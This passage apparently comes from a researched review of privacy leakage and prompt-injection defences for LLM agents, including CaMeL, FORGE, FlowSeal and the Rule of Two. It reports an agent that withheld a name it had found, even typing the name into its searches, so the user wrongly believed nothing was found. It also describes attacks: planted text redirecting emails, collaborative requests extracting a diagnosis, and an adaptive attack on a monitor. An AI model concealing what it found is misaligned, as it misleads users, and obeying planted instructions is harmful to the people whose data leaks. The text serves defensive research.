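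Telling the models to protect privacy appeared to work better, reducing average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had come across it while searching, and in one case it had typed the real name into two of its search queries. A user who saw only the reply would have thought the agent had found nobody.

Wrong identifications can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the agent didn't choose it, the agent named a specific wrong person about 82% of the time. That person could then be blamed for the real interviewee's remarks about colleagues.

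### Does inference control carry over to agents?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 review, argues that the principle behind database controls such as auditing and noise applies to agents, but the methods don't transfer directly. Its reason is that the older work assumed a fixed set of data and statistical questions, whereas agents combine many kinds of changing sources by reasoning in ordinary language.

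Changing data is a real obstacle. Readers may be able to identify the speaker in Li's seventh interview as soon as the paper appears, and no check on the day of release could have ruled that out. But ordinary databases also change, and a company can at least track what it has already disclosed about its own records.

Variety matters less when one organisation owns all the sources. The tables about John share ID numbers, so an ordinary program could refuse to give any one person all three pieces. This would be a form of auditing that uses a list of forbidden combinations instead of Audit Expert's arithmetic. The experiment gives the idea some support, since GPT-5's blocking rate rose from 75.9% to 92.1% when it could consult past queries as well as the list. Qwen's rate fell slightly, which suggests that tracking the queries is better left to a program.

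The most serious difficulty is tracking what answers in ordinary language reveal. Audit Expert could record exactly whose salaries went into each total, but nobody can make a comparable record for a scientist's remark about a failed experiment, because what the remark reveals depends on everything else that has been published.

Adding noise to text has similar problems. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the interviews with plausible false ones, which cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2% and left every model unable to identify the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. Several models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. The edits also made the interviews less useful to honest readers, who can't correct for a false job title the way a statistician can correct for a known amount of noise in a count.

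The review is therefore right about free text, but too pessimistic about tables that a single organisation controls. The old weaknesses still apply to agents. Irons used her payslip to work out Dodd's salary, and an agent with web search has far more outside knowledge than she had.

The review also examined how far existing technology limits what an agent may learn by combining results during a task. It rated ten families of mechanism, including access tokens, sandboxes and role-based permissions. Eight did not meet this requirement at all, and two met it partially: information-flow control and records of where an action came from. Of the review's seven requirements, this was the least satisfied. The review also found no such limit in three typical ways of deploying agents, one of them based on Amazon's Bedrock Agents.

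These ratings describe 89 sources, many of them preprints, so a company may have built something better without publishing it. But *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey that focuses on data, reached a similar view. It found that leaks from combined results and from inference across sessions are the two risks with the least protection, and that only information-flow control covers both. It found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy, so nobody has measured how well that coverage works in a complete system. Labels on data have the same limitation as the list in the experiment with Alice, because somebody has to know which combinations are sensitive before a program can stop them.

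### Small leaks along a chain

Some systems pass a request through a chain of agents, each working on the previous one's output. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) studied how much the final output reveals about the private information each agent used. They measured leakage as mutual information, which is zero when an output reveals nothing about a secret and grows as it reveals more.

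Suppose there are N agents, and the output of agent number i carries at most εᵢ of information about its own secret. They prove that

total leakage ≤ the sum, over all the agents, of 2^(N − i) × εᵢ

For five agents this is 16ε₁ + 8ε₂ + 4ε₃ + 2ε₄ + ε₅. If every agent has the same limit ε, the total can be as high as 31ε, so an operator who tested each agent separately could badly underestimate the whole chain's leakage. The earliest agents have the largest weights in the formula, and Asif and Amiri recommend controlling those agents most strictly.

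The formula's upper limit is looser than it needs to be. The proof assumes that the secrets are independent and that later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the messages they receive. If the agents' other inputs are also unrelated to the secrets, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. The last agent's output carries at most ε₅ about its own secret, and it can't carry more about the earlier secrets than the message it received. The same reasoning applies to each agent back to the first, so the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅. When the limits are equal, the total is at most 5ε, which grows by ε with each agent instead of doubling.

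The measurements also look more like addition. In chains built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and tested on medical exam questions, average leakage was 0.49 with two agents, 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. This comparison is rough because the average isn't the same quantity as the total in the theorem.

The assumption of independence matters more than the exact limit. John's ID number appears in more than one table, and Alice's conclusion depends on that link. If one agent passed on only the number and the next looked up the name, the first agent's message would pass a check, but the final output could still expose John, and neither limit covers that case.

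Asif and Amiri also trained the agents to keep their secrets out of their outputs. In the same Llama chains, average leakage fell from 0.49 to 0.06 with two agents and from 1.05 to 0.14 with five. The agents' success on harmless tasks also fell, from 95% to 89% with two agents and from 87% to 81% with five. An operator can use this method only if it can retrain the models, which many companies that rent models can't do.

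### Agents that remember

Leaks can also build up inside a single agent that keeps notes on its user. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from a US census survey, such as income and marital status. Each user had 80 sessions with a support agent, which wrote a summary after every session. In one version, the agent could read its earlier summaries during the conversation, but not in the other. A model then tried to infer each user's attributes from the complete set of summaries.

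Agents that could read their notes gave better answers. By the later sessions, their notes also revealed more about the users than the other agents' notes did. This happened with all four models tested, and the gap generally widened over time.

In one of the simulated conversations, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session the agent assumes the user works shifts, and the user agrees and adds another detail, which also goes into the notes. The agent wasn't trying to extract anything, but each mention of an attribute made further mentions more likely. When the researchers edited the agent's replies to remove every mention of an attribute, users' later disclosures of it fell about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict.

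Refusing to answer didn't protect the simulated users. In a version where they tried not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss the subject more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess "not covered", which exposed people who had no insurance and wrongly labelled some who did. Refusals also leaked information in the auditing programs that looked at the true data before refusing.

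The best remedy was instructing the agent not to state or assume anything about these attributes unless the user brought them up. This reduced leakage to about the level of the agents that couldn't read their notes, and kept most of the improvement in answers. Anonymising the notes or the users' messages also reduced leakage, but the agents lost most of their ability to follow up on earlier conversations.

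This instruction succeeded because the agent's own remarks had been drawing out the information. Wen and Li's privacy instruction only hid the problem, since the agent in the interview tests had often found the name before it decided to withhold it. Even with this instruction, anyone who obtains the notes can still infer what users revealed unprompted.

The users were simulated, so the size of the effect among real people is uncertain. In a pilot with eight human participants, the model at first inferred more attributes about each participant when memory was on.

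### Compromised agents and honest ones

None of these experiments used planted instructions. The agents that Alice questioned were honest, and the one in Li's study did what its user asked. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that aggregation would remain a problem even if developers solved prompt injection completely, because it arises from ordinary work.

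Suppose a manager asks the office agent who could lead a project next spring. The agent can read a colleague's calendar, which shows regular hospital appointments, and her request for a parking space near the entrance starting in March. It replies that she will probably be on maternity leave. The manager is allowed to see both sources but might never have connected them, and the colleague hasn't told anyone she is pregnant.

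The manager didn't have to ask about a pregnancy. According to Wen and Li, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents can likewise identify people during a harmless-looking analysis without being asked to.

How an operator should divide up its data depends on whether an agent is compromised or honest. If one agent can read the purchases, the customer list and the insurance claims, an attacker who takes it over can combine them at once. Giving each table to a separate agent limits what the attacker gains by taking over one. But it does little against a user who is allowed to question all three agents, which is how Alice found out about John.

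To stop such a user, the company would need a record of what each person has already learned from any agent. That record would contain many of the facts it was meant to protect, so someone who stole it could get those facts without questioning the agents.

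## CaMeL: a design that checks where results may go

A company can control the data itself instead of recording what each person has learned. Under information-flow control, a system labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Anything made from that data gets the same labels, and the system checks them before passing the data on. GitHub's connector has begun to use such labels. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, presents CaMeL, a whole agent built around these labels. The name stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but CaMeL's capabilities are labels on data, unlike Hardy's, which are references that carry the right to use a resource.

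### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on Dual LLM, a design he proposed two years earlier. In both designs, a privileged model plans the work from the user's request alone and never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but can't call any tools. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the quarantined model can't act on it because it can't send mail, and the privileged model never sees it.

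The DeepMind researchers found that Dual LLM still relies on the quarantined model for details that the plan needs, such as an email address, and that planted text can make the model supply the wrong one. The agent then follows the right plan but sends the message to an attacker.

CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. As the interpreter runs the code, it labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and tracks which other values it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

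### Bob's document

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose the company's rules let the agent read the user's files freely, but let it send an email without asking only if the address belongs to a trusted contact who may read everything in the message.

| Step in the program | Label on the result | Check |
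|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | From the notes file, with its permitted readers | Reading is allowed |
| The quarantined model extracts the document's name | From the notes | None, because this step calls no tool |
| The quarantined model extracts Bob's address | From the notes | The answer must look like an email address |
| Fetch the document | From the user's drive, with the document's permitted readers | Reading is allowed |
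| Email the document to the address | None | Is the address trusted, and may its owner read the document? |

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to send out every file on the drive. The privileged model wrote the program before the agent opened the notes, so the program contains no such step. The quarantined model reads the line but cannot act on it.

The attacker could instead get the quarantined model to return a different address. It passes the format check because it is a genuine email address, but fails the final check because it doesn't belong to a trusted contact. The interpreter then stops and asks the user, whereas Dual LLM would have sent the document.

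If the planted text changes the document's name, the agent fetches the wrong file. Bob receives that file only if he was already allowed to read it, so the mistake is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

The design is less convenient when Bob is a new client whose address appears only in the notes. His real address then has the same label as a planted one, so the interpreter can't tell them apart and has to ask the user, who may not know Bob's address.

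### The tasks it loses

AgentDojo is a widely used test with 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give CaMeL's current figures. It completes 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. It therefore loses about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent completes. It also processes and writes nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. (The figure of 67% that some articles quote is older.)

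Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report a much larger loss in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They found that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks are switched on. One likely reason is that many banking tasks depend on details in untrusted text. To pay a bill, for example, an agent has to send money to the account named in the bill, and an attacker would want to control where that money goes.

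Using labels doesn't seem to require this loss of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues built their own labelled agent, which always enforces its policy, and it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. They also wrote a computer-checked proof, which CaMeL lacks, that their system tracks labels correctly.

A plan written in advance is harder to repair. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all do. For instance, an online shop might ask the agent to log in with a code the shop has just emailed to the user. CaMeL's privileged model can't plan for this step because it can't read the shop's page, where the request appears.

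CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. Meta's specially trained SecAlign completed 55%, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded.

The zero is weak evidence of how much ordinary work CaMeL would fail at, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning. But it shows that AgentDojo tests CaMeL on the kind of task that suits it best. An office that sends the same report every Monday could use CaMeL with little loss, but someone who wants an agent to shop around online probably couldn't use it at all.

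### Policies, approvals and false summaries

Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". One limitation they give is that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that every tool has its own policy, so a company with hundreds of tools is likely to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a comparison of defences, leaves CaMeL out of one of its two tests, partly because CaMeL's policies are specific to the benchmark they were written for.

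Users may also get tired of approving actions. A cautious policy will require approval for every new client like Bob, and people who approve many requests stop reading them, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Tallam and Miller, whose company sells AI security, would reserve the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, and let the agent read ordinary data after a basic check. That would reduce the number of requests, but the user would still have to approve sending Bob his document.

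CaMeL doesn't try to stop false content that travels along a permitted route. In the competition scenario with the urgent contract deadline, CaMeL would keep the agent from marking the email as read, because the planner works from the user's request, which doesn't call for that step. But the quarantined model has to read the inbox to summarise it, and planted text could still cause it to omit the deadline.

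Some information can also leak indirectly despite the labels, as the DeepMind researchers acknowledge.

The design also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, CaMeL's planner would treat the attacker's address as the user's choice, so a policy that checked only whether the address came from a trusted source would allow the credentials to be sent. The policy would stop the theft if it also checked who may read the credentials.

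### A monitor outside the agent

An operator can keep the labels without fixing the plan in advance. PCAS, a system from 2026, monitors an ordinary agent from outside and records which messages, tool calls and results each new action depends on. Before an action takes effect, PCAS checks this history against written rules. According to Tallam, it raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds that no violations occurred in the monitored runs, so the remaining 7% presumably has another cause, such as unfinished tasks.

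Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe what appears to be a newer version of the system, now called FORGE. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger, and the agent opens a confidential file and tries to email it. One rule stops this:

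deny(action) if external(action) and tainted(action) and secret(action)

An event is "tainted" if it came from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted event. "Secret" is defined the same way for confidential sources. The email depends on both the supplier's document, which is tainted, and the confidential file, which is secret, so FORGE blocks it. It would allow an email that depended on only one of them. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

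Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. In every row below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model stay on task.

| Added defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A list of permitted tools, chosen from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
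| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with a policy on each action's details | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict policy comes from FIDES, an earlier labelling system, and forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The more detailed policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. The agent completes nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under the strict policy, with about the same security. But it still completes a quarter fewer tasks with the detailed policy than without it, while the much simpler list of tools reduces the number by only an eighth.

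A monitor can also make an agent more useful. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE enforced the airline's rules on bookings and refunds, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. An agent that breaks these rules has usually failed the task, so stopping it and explaining why gives it another chance.

FORGE's guarantee covers only actions that pass through the monitor, and only to the extent that the rules are correct. A language model can translate a company's written policy into rules, but there is no guarantee that the translation is accurate.

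The AgentDojo attacks were also fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues warn that many earlier defences looked strong until attackers adapted to them. They tested Progent, another system that checks tool calls from outside, with an attack written to get past it. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adapted one 2.6%, against 25.8% with no defence. This result is encouraging, but they used a small model and a single handwritten attack, which may have been weak. They also build security tools of this kind.

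### Private records on a shared page

The systems described so far were built mainly to stop planted instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who get private information from an agent by asking it to do ordinary work. In one scenario, Emily wants her ex-husband Mark's mental health diagnosis, which Jane's agent can access. If she asks for it directly, the agent checks whether Mark has consented, but if she invites the agent to add notes about Mark to a shared page, it may treat this as routine collaboration and write down the diagnosis.

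In FlowSeal, the researchers' defence, the owner or the company registers each sensitive record with a list of people who may receive it. FlowSeal tracks which of these records the agent has read, and a program holds every outgoing message or edit for checking, so the defence doesn't rely on the agent to notice a leak. The program lets the material through to trusted recipients and withholds it from banned ones. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the records with the proposed text and answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees Emily's conversation with the agent, so she can't persuade it to approve the text.

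Three attacks of this kind exposed between 44% and 76% of the private items when the defence relied on detailed instructions to the agent, and between 0.5% and 2.3% when it was FlowSeal. With FlowSeal, the agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% with the best of the five other defences.

FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was appropriate. In another test, the data's owner would consent if asked, and the agent was supposed to ask and then share the data. With FlowSeal, the agent shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

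### Summaries, counts and yes-or-no answers

A label works well for a whole file. If only three people may read a contract, the system can refuse to send it to a fourth without understanding it. Deciding what the fourth person may learn about the contract is much harder.

The charity wants to publish a page showing the number of donors in each town. FORGE's rule would stop a planted comment from getting donors' names onto the page, because the page would then depend on both an untrusted comment and private records. But the rule would also block the page the director asked for, since the counts come from the same private records.

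Someone therefore has to decide when a result has lost enough detail to be released, a step that security researchers call declassification. The label isn't enough to decide this because it records where the result came from, not how much it reveals. "Leeds: 412 donors" and "Little Haddon: 1 donor" have the same source and the same label, but a villager who knows of one regular giver in Little Haddon can learn something from the second.

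The charity could check counts with methods from statistical databases, such as a minimum group size and a check on earlier answers. A written summary is harder to judge. "Our largest gift came from a retired surgeon in the north" contains no name or amount, but her neighbours may still recognise her.

Garby and colleagues describe an option in FIDES that lets small values, such as yes-or-no answers, through on the grounds that their influence is limited. This is a reasonable argument about planted text, since an attacker who can change only a "yes" to a "no" can't insert an address or a command, but it is a poor argument about secrets. A "yes" to the question of whether Mark has depression reveals the whole diagnosis, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 1,024 possible salaries apart.

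The option was off in FIDES's own tests. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer of a particular run can't tell whether a released value was harmless or a leak. In their system, a program can relax a label only through an explicit instruction, so a reviewer can find each place where this happens but still has to decide whether it was right.

FlowSeal leaves that decision to its second language model. To test the labels without that model, the researchers replaced its answer for unknown recipients with a fixed one. When the answer was always "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When it was always "safe", the agent completed 79.4% of them, but the shared-page attack exposed 24.9% of the private items, up from 0.5%.

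FlowSeal's mathematical guarantee holds only when the model makes no mistakes. Shim and colleagues found that the model sometimes misses a secret that has been reworded and sometimes blocks a harmless message that mentions a record by name. It is sensibly instructed to block any text that confirms or denies what a record contains. If it blocked only true statements, Emily could find the right diagnosis by proposing several and seeing which one it blocked, much as a refusal revealed the bonuses in Nissim's example.

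CaMeL also judges each message separately, so a fact spread over several harmless-looking messages might get through. Even if a recipient is allowed to read every source, a result that combines them may reveal too much. Tallam writes that engineers have no standard component for deciding this, although they have one for keeping commands separate from data in a database.

### The Rule of Two

Many companies won't want to label all their data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply with a list of the agent's tools. Until models can reliably recognise planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a single session:

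- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers agents that do damage without sending data out. The restaurant's booking agent reads strangers' requests and can cancel bookings. If its owner counts the booking system as sensitive, the agent has all three properties, and a person would have to confirm before it cancelled every table on Saturday night.

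HTS, Meta's support tool for Instagram, seems to have had all three as well. The rule would have allowed this with a reliable check, but the comparison of email addresses proved unreliable.

In Meta's example of an email assistant, each choice makes the assistant less useful. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it can't help with a message from a new customer. If it has no access to private data, it can't look anything up in the inbox. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or needs approval for each draft, the user has to deal with the other replies herself. Meta admits that some of the most popular uses, such as agents that work unattended, won't fit the rule easily.

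The rule's great advantage is that it works regardless of how clever an attack is. An agent that can't contact anyone can't send out a customer list, however persuasive the planted text, and nobody has to label the list or write a policy for it. But the developer has to identify the agent's powers correctly, and before EchoLeak it was easy to miss that Copilot could reach outsiders.

Meta also describes a way to keep more of an agent's usefulness. The agent can browse the web first and then, before it opens any internal system, lose its ability to communicate for the rest of the session. This would suit someone comparing public prices with the company's own costs, but not the charity, whose agent has to publish after reading the private records.

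### Limits on a misled agent

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will succeed. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to her, and her employer expects some of the lies to work, so the company's software caps the refund she can give each customer and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the same job and to apply them to the agent.

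OpenAI doubts that filters are enough on their own, because recognising a well-written attack is as hard as recognising a lie. It cites a planted email from 2025 that looked like ordinary correspondence about a company restructuring. The attack worked half the time in tests with one particular user request.

The best argument for this approach is that the agent can keep all three of Meta's properties. It can read a complaint from a stranger, look up the order and send the money back without supervision. But it can't handle unusual cases alone, so a customer with an honest claim above the limit has to wait for a person. The company also accepts some small losses from dishonest claims.

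A limit works best when the company can measure the harm and tolerate a little of it. A shop can cap a refund at £50, but no similar cap would protect Mark's diagnosis, because a single leak does the damage. For private data, the limit has to be on how many records the agent can open or who can receive them, which is again a matter of permissions and labels.

OpenAI checks the flow of data in ChatGPT with a feature it calls Safe Url. It is supposed to detect when the model has been misled into sending out information it learned in a conversation, for example in a web address. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. The same check covers web browsing in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its Deep Research agent. OpenAI says such cases are rare because the model usually refuses first, but it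 gives no figures for how often Safe Url catches the rest.

Safe Url is much narrower than CaMeL because it checks what is about to leave instead of controlling the whole plan. It is therefore easier to add to an existing product, and it interrupts users only when something seems wrong. GitHub's labels go further, but their enforcement in Copilot CLI is still experimental. Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE with Copilot Chat, Microsoft's coding assistant. FORGE held back new code until security scans had covered every recent edit. The agent could run the missing scans and try again, so the rule delayed its work but didn't prevent any of it.
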